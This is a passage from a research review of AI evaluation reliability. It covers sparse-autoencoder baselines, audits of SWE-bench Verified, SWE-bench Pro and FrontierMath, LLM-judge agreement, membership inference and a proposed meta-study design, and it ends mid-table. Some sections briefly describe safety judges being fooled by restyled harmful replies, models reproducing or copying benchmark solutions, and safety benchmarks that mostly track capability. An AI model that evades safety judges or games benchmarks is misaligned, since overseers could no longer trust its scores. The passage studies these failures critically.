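Across two models, three layers and two designs, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Because each SAE had only three training runs, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equal performance.

If an SAE with random decoder directions does as well on a test as a trained one, a high score on that test can't be evidence that training found meaningful directions. The trained SAE may still have found them, so a tie would be informative mainly about the test. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

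Probing is an example of a measure that can be too easy to satisfy. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so picking the best one gives a fairly good score even if training never shaped what activates it.

### How random are the random baselines?

The handicapped SAEs' good scores are less surprising partly because probing and interpretability tests use only the encoder. Chanin demonstrated this by shuffling the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that each latent had the wrong one. He also tested an SAE with entirely random weights, adjusted to have the same number of active latents.

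| | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling made no difference to the first two measures, so a frozen decoder can affect them only by changing what the encoder learns. With the encoder frozen, which is the harder test, the probing score fell from 0.721 to 0.638, where 0.5 is chance.

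The other feature is that the soft-frozen decoder, the only baseline to match the trained SAE on causal editing, can still learn a good deal about where the useful directions lie. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can also have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the decoder's directions have practically no chance of matching an arbitrary concept closely, but this doesn't rule out a partial match. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.681. With a completely frozen decoder, the near-tie on causal editing disappears.

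SAEs with entirely random weights did clearly worse than trained ones on all six measures Chanin examined. But the random SAE's probing score of 0.744 was about two-thirds of the way from chance to the trained SAE's score, so a reader who saw only that number might mistake it for a modest success.

### Can the benchmarks rank autoencoders?

Developers of a new SAE design usually claim a small improvement over earlier ones. Chanin helped create SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, and later examined whether it can detect such small improvements.

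He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. From the spread of the scores, he calculated the smallest difference between two SAEs, each tested once, that would be significant at the 5 per cent level. For probing with one latent, this threshold was 0.035. That is more than the gap of 0.029 between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder in the earlier table, although those figures were averages over three runs. For a newer version of the probing test, which uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues instead of five, the threshold is only 0.004.

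Two of the six measures had worse problems than noise. Both involve removing the latents most associated with a concept and checking what a classifier can no longer do. With 500 latents removed, SAEs scored lower the longer they trained. Chanin also built artificial activations with known directions and a perfect SAE for them. On one of the two removal measures, at its standard setting of ten latents, 11 of 35 imperfect SAEs beat the perfect one. The probing test worked much better, and its scores mostly rose with the SAEs' true quality.

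Similar SAEs were hard to tell apart even with the sounder measures. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures and settings showed differences between the variants that he could confidently separate from chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including the original one-latent probing test, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. A team that trained each variant only once could easily report a lead that was due to chance.

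Some evidence suggests that published improvements to SAEs have produced little overall gain. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found only a slight upward trend in probing performance, which was not statistically significant. Probing may not measure what the newer designs improved. Noise of this size can't explain the large gaps in *AxBench*, such as the one between SAEs and prompting.

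A change that improves an SAE's score on one measure can also make the SAE less useful. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether latents stay active when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Allowing 128 active latents instead of 32 improved reconstruction, but the chance that a rare latent stayed active after rewording fell from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent. Rare latents tend to be only just strong enough to be selected, so a small change in wording can deactivate them. This matters if a developer wants to use a latent to detect some unusual behaviour.

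The same team designed a training method that raised this survival rate by 8.8 percentage points on texts not used to develop the method, with little change in reconstruction. Other researchers have not yet confirmed the improvement.

### Finding concepts that nobody labelled

The strongest argument for SAEs is that most of these comparisons test them on the wrong task. Difference in means, probes and fine-tuning all need examples of a concept that someone has already identified. SAEs don't, an advantage that Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Kantamneni and colleagues describe probing as only a proxy for usefulness, and add that even a model's true concepts might give a probe only a slight advantage over raw activations. If so, losing to logistic regression is poor evidence that an SAE's concepts are wrong.

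Kantamneni and colleagues made two discoveries about datasets with the help of latents. In a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a latent that responded mainly to full stops distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, which led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another latent led them to sentences that appeared to be mislabelled. The majority vote of three language models later differed from 25 per cent of the labels in a sample of 1,000.

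The team then showed that logistic regression could reveal both problems. For the full stops, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. They therefore do not count either case as an advantage for SAEs. But by then they knew what to look for, and logistic regression might not have led anyone to the problems without that knowledge.

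The latent also did considerably better than logistic regression on the sentences whose labels the language models rejected. The two had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent must have done worse on the other sentences. The comparison assumes that the language models' majority vote is correct, but the models rejected nearly twice the 13 per cent of labels that people had disputed in an earlier check.

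A fairer test of discovery would give groups of investigators models with hidden behaviours and compare how many behaviours each group finds using an SAE, a simpler tool, or only questions to the model. The groups would need to start without knowing what to look for and have the same amount of time.

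## How have new benchmarks and automated graders fared under audit?

Benchmarks and automated graders, like detectors, depend on reference standards. A coding benchmark relies on its tests and a mathematics benchmark on its answer key. A language model that grades answers is only as trustworthy as the comparison with human opinion that supports it. In 2026 OpenAI and the research organisation Epoch AI re-examined three prominent benchmarks that they had created or recommended, and found faults in a large share of the problems.

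### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures whether a model can repair faults in open-source Python software. The model receives the code and a user's description of the problem, but not the tests that decide whether the repair works. The software's developers wrote those tests to go with one particular repair, so a different but equally good repair can fail them.

OpenAI worked with the original SWE-bench team to remove the unfair problems. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three people labelling each one. OpenAI excluded a problem if any of the three raised a serious objection. This removed 68.3 per cent of the problems, and OpenAI released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2 per cent of the new set, compared with 16 per cent of the original, and OpenAI concluded that the original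 had understated what models could do. The new set also had a higher proportion of easy problems, but success rates rose even among problems of similar estimated difficulty.

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI investigated why. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 82 of these problems (59.4 per cent). In 49, the tests required a detail that the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name. In another 26, the tests covered features that the description didn't ask for. For example, one description mentioned a single bug, but the developers had fixed three at once and the tests checked all three. The other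 seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 audited problems, which o3 had often failed. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so this sample will contain an unusually high share of them. The audit directly supports a count of 82 faulty problems, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500, rather than the 297 that projecting the rate onto all of them would give. If the 138 include every problem that o3 struggled with, the true figure for this kind of fault is probably not much higher, because a model can't keep passing a test that rejects correct solutions unless it guesses or remembers the solution the test accepts. The other 362 problems could still have tests so weak that bad repairs pass, and an audit of failures is a poor way to find those.

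In an earlier report for Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) used a sample of hard problems to estimate how much of the whole benchmark was invalid. They examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6 per cent of the benchmark. Applying the same rate to problems that only one or two systems had solved raised the estimate to 10 per cent. They judged strictly to get an upper limit, yet OpenAI's count is well above it. The two teams may have used different standards for when a hard problem is unfair. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives the estimate of 5 to 10 per cent.

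### Faults that make scores too high

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training, which raises scores, whereas unfair tests lower them. It had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or descriptions word for word. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed hints, so another model checked the strongest examples for them.

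OpenAI published examples instead of a count, so the effect on scores is hard to estimate. One clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If the model solved all 31 from memory, that added about six percentage points to its score, but some of them may have been easier than the reviewers thought.

A repair can also pass fair tests without being good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of the software review 296 repairs by AI models and 47 of the original human repairs, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human repairs. After adjustment for this strictness, the models' average success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the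 automated tests. About half the models' repairs that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a rejected repair, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The gap shows that a score of 60 per cent doesn't mean a model can finish 60 per cent of such jobs unaided.

One of METR's results seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. The maintainers reviewed 31 repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid repair for only one of the problems. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for one in 27 extends to 19 per cent, and the three projects in METR's sample did not include Django, which supplies nearly half the benchmark. A repair that fails an unfair test can also be bad for some other reason. So unfair tests may be common and still lower models'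 scores by less than you would expect from their number.

OpenAI helped create the benchmark it was criticising, which makes its findings more credible. But it also sells models that compete on the benchmark, and according to METR, Anthropic's models had held the lead for most of the benchmark's history. The exact count of faulty problems would be more convincing if it came from an organisation that doesn't sell models.

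### SWE-bench Pro

In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. It has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) adopted it for its public dashboard, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes it as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, about five months after making it.

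OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged as suspicious in a coding benchmark. In the first, AI agents investigated each task before a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 per cent of the whole benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent.

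Unlike the earlier 59.4 per cent, these percentages are shares of the whole public set. They are too low if the filter missed faults in the other 445 tasks, and may be too high if reviewers find more faults in tasks they expect to be faulty. The engineers formed a view before reading the filter's analysis, which should have reduced this bias, but they apparently had no unflagged tasks mixed in for comparison. In a LessWrong discussion titled *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, one contributor reports checking the whole set and finding 15 to 24 per cent of tasks unsolvable, which is a lower figure but for a narrower category of fault.

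Models must have passed some of the SWE-bench Pro tasks that OpenAI considers unfair, whether by guessing what the tests checked for or by knowing the solution. The best models had already reached 80.3 per cent, but if all 249 broken tasks were impossible, no model could have scored above 65.9 per cent. Some of the 249 have tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks. Treating those as passable raises the ceiling only to about 75 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

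### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had experts write and check, with funding from OpenAI. Epoch originally estimated that 7 per cent of the problems had errors. Epoch's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reported known, uncorrected errors in 2 per cent of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10 per cent to be cautious.

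The real figure was much higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that, after people checked the flags, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 per cent. Errors were about as common in the research-level problems (19 of 50) as in the others (128 of 300).

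These errors undermine a conclusion that Epoch drew in 2025. It had found that models, over many attempts, had together solved 57 per cent of the problems in the easier tiers, and guessed that more attempts would not take this above 70 per cent. It allowed another 10 per cent for errors, which left about 20 per cent of the problems out of the models' reach. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, that 20 per cent disappears, and even a perfect mathematician might have scored below 70 per cent against that answer key.

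Errors in FrontierMath mostly lower scores, because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, and a model would rarely match a wrong answer in the key by chance. Correcting the errors raised all models' scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to two summaries of Epoch's announcement, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) and Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

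Close rankings can still change. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two earlier corrections, both from January 2026. One fixed a fault in the grading software and raised the scores of five model versions, all from OpenAI. The other fixed a badly stated problem, which two of the same five then solved. The private set has 48 problems, so each correction added about two percentage points to the score of each version that benefited.

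### Which way the faults moved the scores

| Benchmark | Creator | Auditor | Finding | Effect on models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI and the SWE-bench team | OpenAI | 82 faulty problems among 138 often failed | too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI and the SWE-bench team | OpenAI | Models had seen some solutions | too high |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI and the SWE-bench team | METR | About half of passing repairs not acceptable | too high as a measure of usable work |
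| SWE-bench Pro | Scale AI | OpenAI | 200 or 249 broken tasks out of 731 | mostly too low, sometimes too high |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | Epoch AI | Errors in 147 of 350 problems | mostly too low |

The initial reports on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath were too optimistic about the benchmarks' quality, but the flaws often made models look worse. OpenAI uses coding benchmarks to help decide whether a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards, so a score that is too low could delay them.

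The table may also exaggerate how often faults lower scores. Developers tend to investigate when a strong model fails or progress stalls, which leads them to unfair tests and wrong answer keys. They have less reason to check the problems that models solve. When METR checked them, it found that many of the solutions were not good enough.

### How well do LLM judges agree with people?

Many tasks have neither tests nor an answer key, so researchers often use a language model as the grader. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) helped establish this practice with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4 choose the better of two answers to open-ended questions and compared its choices with those of human experts. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85 per cent of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81 per cent. With ties included, the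 figures were 66 and 63 per cent.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa measures what remains:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With two equally common options, chance agreement is 50 per cent, so GPT-4's 85 per cent agreement with people becomes a kappa of 0.70, and people's 81 per cent agreement with each other becomes 0.62. On this task, GPT-4 matched people about as well as they matched each other.

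Raw agreement, like plain accuracy, can mislead when one label is rare, as it often is in safety tests. Suppose people read 1,000 chatbot replies and label 50 of them harmful.

| | Harmful according to people | Harmless according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels it harmful | 10 | 20 |
| Judge labels it harmless | 40 | 930 |

The judge agrees with people on 94 per cent of the 1,000 replies. But it labels 97 per cent of the replies harmless and people label 95 per cent harmless, so they would agree 92.3 per cent of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.22, and the judge misses four-fifths of the replies that people label harmful.

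Kappa has its own weakness because it depends on how common each label is. A judge that correctly labels 90 per cent of harmful replies and 90 per cent of harmless ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the replies are harmful, but 0.43 if one in 20 is. Its true-positive and false-positive rates are the same in both cases, so papers that report those rates are easier to compare.

### Judges on harder and safety-related answers

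Zheng and colleagues didn't claim that their result extended to every kind of grading. They reported that GPT-4 often changed its verdict when they swapped the order of the two answers. With the standard prompt, it also misjudged 14 of 20 answers to math questions, but only three when it had a reference answer.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on pairs in which one answer was objectively right and the other wrong. Both answers came from the same model, so their style offered few clues. GPT-4o did only slightly better than random guessing, although models trained to reason at length did considerably better. The 2023 result is compatible with this because it measured agreement with people's preferences between chat replies, not the ability to identify the correct answer to a difficult question. For the same reason, the 85 per cent figure doesn't justify using a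 judge on hard mathematics.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 automated judges with human graders on simple factual questions. Even the best judges gave models scores that differed from the human scores by up to five points, but several much weaker judges still ranked the models reasonably well.

Rankings are less reliable when the models differ in style. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that apologetic wording alone could shift judges' preferences about which reply was safer by up to 98 per cent, and that larger judges were not consistently more resistant. A model that apologises more could therefore rank above an equally safe one. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, changed the style of harmful replies and found that the share a safety judge missed could rise by up to 24 percentage points. When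 they altered the replies to deceive the judges, some judges classified every harmful reply as safe.

These worst cases don't show how often a judge fails on ordinary material. In the earlier re-test of hallucination detectors, a judge was much more accurate than word overlap at labelling short factual answers. Judges seem most reliable when the question is easy for them or a reference answer is available, and a high agreement rate under those conditions is weak evidence of how reliable they are in adversarial safety tests.

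### Detecting training data without looking at the model

OpenAI looked for contamination by getting models to recite solutions. Membership inference is a more general approach that tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest version measures the probability the model assigns to the text, which is usually higher for text it was trained on. A well-known refinement, Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, on the theory that an unseen text will contain a few words to which the model gives very low probability.

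To test such methods, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers often sort texts by date instead. WikiMIA, the test set released with Min-K% Prob in 2023, takes its members from old Wikipedia articles and its non-members from articles about events in 2023 or later, after the models had finished training.

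The WikiMIA benchmark tests whether a method can tell which Wikipedia articles were in a language model's training data ("members"), but its members are older than its non-members. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed that "blind" classifiers can separate the two groups without consulting a language model, using simple clues such as the dates a text mentions or the words it uses. On WikiMIA, looking for dates caught about 95 per cent of the members at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, compared with about 43 per cent for the best published method. Blind classifiers also beat the published results on other popular test sets, including ones made from books and scientific papers.

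A blind classifier is useless in practice, because its output would be the same for every model. Since it still succeeds on these test sets, a high score on them is not evidence that a method detects training data. The published methods might still detect it while also benefiting from the dates.

Separating those possibilities requires members and non-members from the same source, divided at random. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) used such data in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, with models whose training data is public, and found that most methods barely beat random guessing. They suggest this is because the models see each text only about once during training, and because so much text resembles other text that the boundary between members and non-members is blurred.

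Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) later reported somewhat more favourable results in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained many reference models, some with a given text and some without, and compared the target model with both groups. This stronger method beat chance on models with up to a billion parameters, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 under realistic training conditions. Few outsiders could afford to apply it to a leading commercial model.

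Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. They argue that an accusation of contamination needs a known false-positive rate, and that measuring one would require an otherwise identical model that never saw the text. They accept some other evidence, including a model reciting long passages it could not plausibly have guessed. By that standard, OpenAI's transcripts are better evidence of contamination than a membership score would be, at least for problems where a model reproduced the exact fix.

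### Predicting a full score from a few questions

Running a model on every question of a large benchmark is expensive. In benchmark prediction, researchers try to estimate the full score from a small selection of questions. They use the results of many earlier models on every question to pick an informative subset, for example by grouping questions that the same models tended to get right and taking one from each group. A new model answers only the subset, and a statistical model estimates its results on the rest.

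*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reported that 100 well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, to within about two percentage points on average. Using 100 random questions instead would give an average error of about 3.7 points for a model that gets 70 per cent right.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for predicting a model's benchmark score from a subset of the questions, using 19 benchmarks. One simple method chose the questions at random and used earlier models' results to fit a regression that predicts the missing answers. It beat most of the more elaborate methods. Much of the benefit therefore came from using earlier models' results, and careful selection of the questions added little.

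All the methods worked best when the new model resembled the earlier ones. When the new model was more accurate than any earlier one, the methods performed much worse, and no existing method consistently beat the plain average over a random sample. This is because, if no earlier model could solve a question, the earlier models' results contain no information about which other questions a model that solves it will get right.

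The plain average doesn't have this problem, because a random sample is unbiased for any model, however unusual. Zhang and colleagues introduced a method that is also unbiased. It predicts the new model's result on every question, averages those predictions, and then adds their average error on a random sample. Suppose the predictions average 60 per cent over the whole benchmark and 58 per cent on the sampled questions, but the model gets 68 per cent of the sampled questions right. The estimate is then 60 + 10, or 70 per cent. Better predictions make the estimate more precise, but it remains unbiased even if they are poor.

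This method consistently beat the plain average, even for models better than all the earlier ones. The result comes from the researchers who proposed the method, so it needs confirmation from others, though they describe the gains as modest and still dependent on similarity between models. Any of the better methods can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to score another model of a familiar kind. For a model that may surpass all its predecessors, asking more questions is still the most reliable way to get a more precise score.

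## How could the bias be measured across AI evaluation as a whole?

Every re-test described so far covers one kind of evaluation method, so none can show how common optimistic bias is across AI evaluation. The most direct way to find out would be to repeat Buchka and colleagues' survey of bioinformatic methods with AI evaluation methods. That survey looked at how pairs of methods compared in the papers that introduced new methods and then in neutral comparisons. A limited search of preprints and the web turned up no such study of AI evaluation as of late 2026, though one may exist.

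### What the nearest audits measure

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language, and used principal component analysis to combine them into one capabilities score per model. This method finds the weighted sum of the results that varies most between models. The score captured 71 per cent of the variation. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark.

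| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

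The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench are at least as closely tied to general ability as ordinary capability tests. A developer could train a larger model and present its better score on ETHICS as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. ETHICS could have this problem even if the paper that introduced it reported every score correctly. The correlations show what a benchmark measures, but not whether its authors exaggerated how well it works. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

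*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited a much larger set of papers. From 112,303 search results, a language model picked out 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The audit compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the tests, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The median paper lagged by 10.45 points, more than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag grew by about four points a year.

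Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median lag was only 3.52 points. The size of the lag is therefore uncertain, but it stayed above zero under every assumption they tried.

A paper can accurately report results from an outdated model and still mislead readers who apply them to newer systems. About half the abstracts make this more likely because their conclusions are about AI in general. A reader told that "AI" fails at a task may then underestimate current models, which is a different error from overrating an evaluation method. Gringras and Salahshoor left rerunning the evaluations to others.

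*One prompt is not enough* (2026) comes closer to measuring inflated scores. It compares the published benchmark scores of embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, with the scores the same models get from a range of plausible prompts. Most of the published scores were above the median for those prompts, perhaps because developers reported the score from the prompt that worked best. If they all did this to a similar extent, the scores would be too high but the gaps between models would be about right. The study also concerns models rather than methods for evaluating them.

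Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28 per cent. Papers also can't cite re-tests done after they are published, so this result is weak evidence of how often later re-tests occur.

### Why existing re-tests cannot simply be averaged

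Researchers don't choose methods to re-test at random, so averaging the drops in performance across existing re-tests could give a misleading estimate of the bias, though it would be much easier than running new ones. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* proposes a team to replicate safety papers and lists five criteria for choosing them, including whether a paper seems unlikely to replicate or generalise. This criterion makes sense for a team with limited money that wants to find important errors, but the share of its chosen papers that fail to replicate would be a poor estimate for the field.

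Suppose 20 of 100 papers have a serious fault. A team tests the 20 papers that look most suspicious and finds that ten are faulty. The failure rate in its sample is 50 per cent, although the rate across all 100 papers is 20 per cent. The proposal predicts that most replications will find at most two very minor issues, and it mentions the possibility of letting other researchers vote on which papers to test. A vote would reduce the influence of the team's own suspicions, but the papers that researchers vote for won't be a random sample either.

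Selective publication adds to the problem. A team that re-tests an influential detector may write up the result only if it finds a fault, because a fault is more interesting to report.

Re-testers can also run a method badly. Under the replication proposal, they would write each method's code from scratch, following the paper exactly. This can reveal that the paper left out an important detail, but a mistake in the new code can look like a failure of the method. The proposal describes a replication as "just as dubious as the paper itself", and re-testers would ask the original authors for help when a result doesn't replicate. In the second re-test of hallucination detectors, some of the poor results were hard to interpret because the team used its own code for older methods.

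Several re-testers have also introduced their own detectors, which gives them a reason to want the older ones to do badly. A similar incentive exists in research on SMOTE, the technique for training classifiers on rare classes, where Intharah and colleagues found that 68 of 69 studies proposing a method ranked their own method best overall. A method that led in one study fell below the new proposal in every later study that included it. Someone who counted those later studies as re-tests would conclude that no lead ever survives, but those studies were also proposing new methods.

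As Boulesteix and colleagues suggest, such papers are still useful for comparing the older methods with each other, because their authors have little reason to favour one over another.

Finally, a re-test can differ from the original because the language models have changed. *CARE-MH* (2026) repeated published evaluations of mental-health chatbots. The results were nearly identical to the originals with the same grader, GPT-4o, and the same chatbots, but many scores changed considerably with newer chatbots. A team that tested only the newer chatbots might have blamed the original papers for a change that came from the models. One of the three benchmarks could not be fully reproduced because companies had withdrawn the models that did the grading.

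### A design based on matched pairs

A study of the whole field could avoid many of these problems by choosing which methods to include before looking at any results. Researchers would list the papers that introduced detectors, automated graders or similar methods in certain years, and draw a random sample. From each sampled paper, they would take the new method and one randomly chosen older method that the paper compared it with. Using one pair per paper stops a single unusual paper from counting many times.

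*Frontier Lag* shows that software can screen papers on this scale, but also that the list will have gaps. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their search found only about 60 per cent of the relevant papers in two large topic areas. Finding more of the papers would take several kinds of search, including searches for little-cited papers.

For each pair, the researchers would record both methods' scores in the introducing paper and in every neutral comparison available. If I is the new method's lead in the introducing paper and N is its average lead in the neutral comparisons, then:

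inflation of the lead = I − N

The average of I − N over all pairs estimates how much the lead is inflated, and the average of N estimates the real advantage. Each method's separate scores are also needed, because inflation that affects both methods equally doesn't change I − N.

The subtraction is only fair if the two comparisons use similar models, data and metrics. Ren and colleagues use the Brier score to show how a poor match can mislead. The score measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the actual outcomes. It can fairly compare two techniques for improving those probabilities on one model, but across different models its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, so it mostly reflects differences in accuracy.

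When re-testers can't match the original study exactly, they can change one thing at a time. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) does this in replicating a study of language models that look for security flaws in blockchain programs. The original study used three GPT versions that OpenAI planned to shut down in 2026. The replication first repeats the work with the same prompts, data and metrics, then tries other families of models.

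Suppose a new detector leads by 0.08 in the paper that introduces it. Independent researchers tune both detectors on the original data and find a lead of 0.06. The lead is 0.03 on new data from the same model and 0.01 on data from a newer model. Tuning then explains 0.02 of the drop, and the choice of data explains 0.03. The last 0.02 comes from the change of model, and it shows that the paper overstated its result only if the paper claimed the lead would hold on newer models.

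Such close matching will often be impossible because papers leave out too much. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 36 of 3,052 papers disclosed all the settings that applied to the model they tested, such as whether it could use tools.

The people who extract the results should not know which paper introduced which method. One person could read the scores from copies of the papers with authors' names, method names and phrases like "our method" removed. Someone else, who hasn't seen the scores, would record any links between the authors and each method, including shared grants and former supervisors. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes labelling every published score as coming from the model's developer, a third party or a collaboration. Those labels would help, but this study would need to know who developed the evaluation method, which is often not who produced the score.

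Neutral comparisons depend on their authors' choices too. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* warns that even neutral studies can favour methods the authors know well, and that readers can only partly check neutrality. Averaging several neutral comparisons of each pair would make the result depend less on any one team's choices.

The most important step is to include re-runs that nobody has published. The researchers could ask other teams for theirs, but those teams may not remember or share them. It would be better to commission a new re-run for every sampled pair and publish all the results. That would be expensive, since the replication proposal estimates that computing alone could cost thousands of dollars even for a minimal replication. At $3,000 each, 60 re-runs would cost $180,000, not including salaries.

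AI agents might reduce the cost of re-tests. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces 310 tasks in which an agent tries to recreate a figure from a published paper without seeing the figure. The agent can use a seventh of one high-end graphics processor for an hour, so it often runs a smaller version of the experiment. The study doesn't report how many of the original findings held up.

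These agents would need different training before they could measure optimistic bias. The automated grader that trains them rewards figures that look like the originals and support the paper's claim, although it also checks for cheating. An agent trained this way may learn to confirm the claims it reads. An agent for this study should get the same reward for a careful re-run whether or not it reproduces the original lead.

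Even a perfect set of pairs would not show whether the old method was a good enough comparison, because a new method can keep its lead over a poor one. The researchers could add a strong simple baseline to each re-run. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) describes software that builds such baselines for prediction tasks. These baselines matched or beat the published deep-learning method on 12 of 36 tasks.

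### An invented example

Suppose researchers apply this design to 60 pairs of detectors, and the new detectors lead by an average of 0.08 AUROC in the papers that introduced them and 0.03 in published neutral comparisons. The inflation is then 0.05, and the real advantage of 0.03 is less than half of what the new detectors' authors reported.

The precision of that estimate depends on the number of pairs and how much I − N varies between them. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.02, chance alone gives I − N a standard deviation of 0.04. If the true inflation also varies between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.06, the combined standard deviation is √(0.04² + 0.06²), or 0.072. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average inflation then runs from about 0.03 to 0.07, but with only four pairs it would include zero.

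Now suppose that the published neutral comparisons fall into two groups.

| Published re-tests | Pairs | Average lead |
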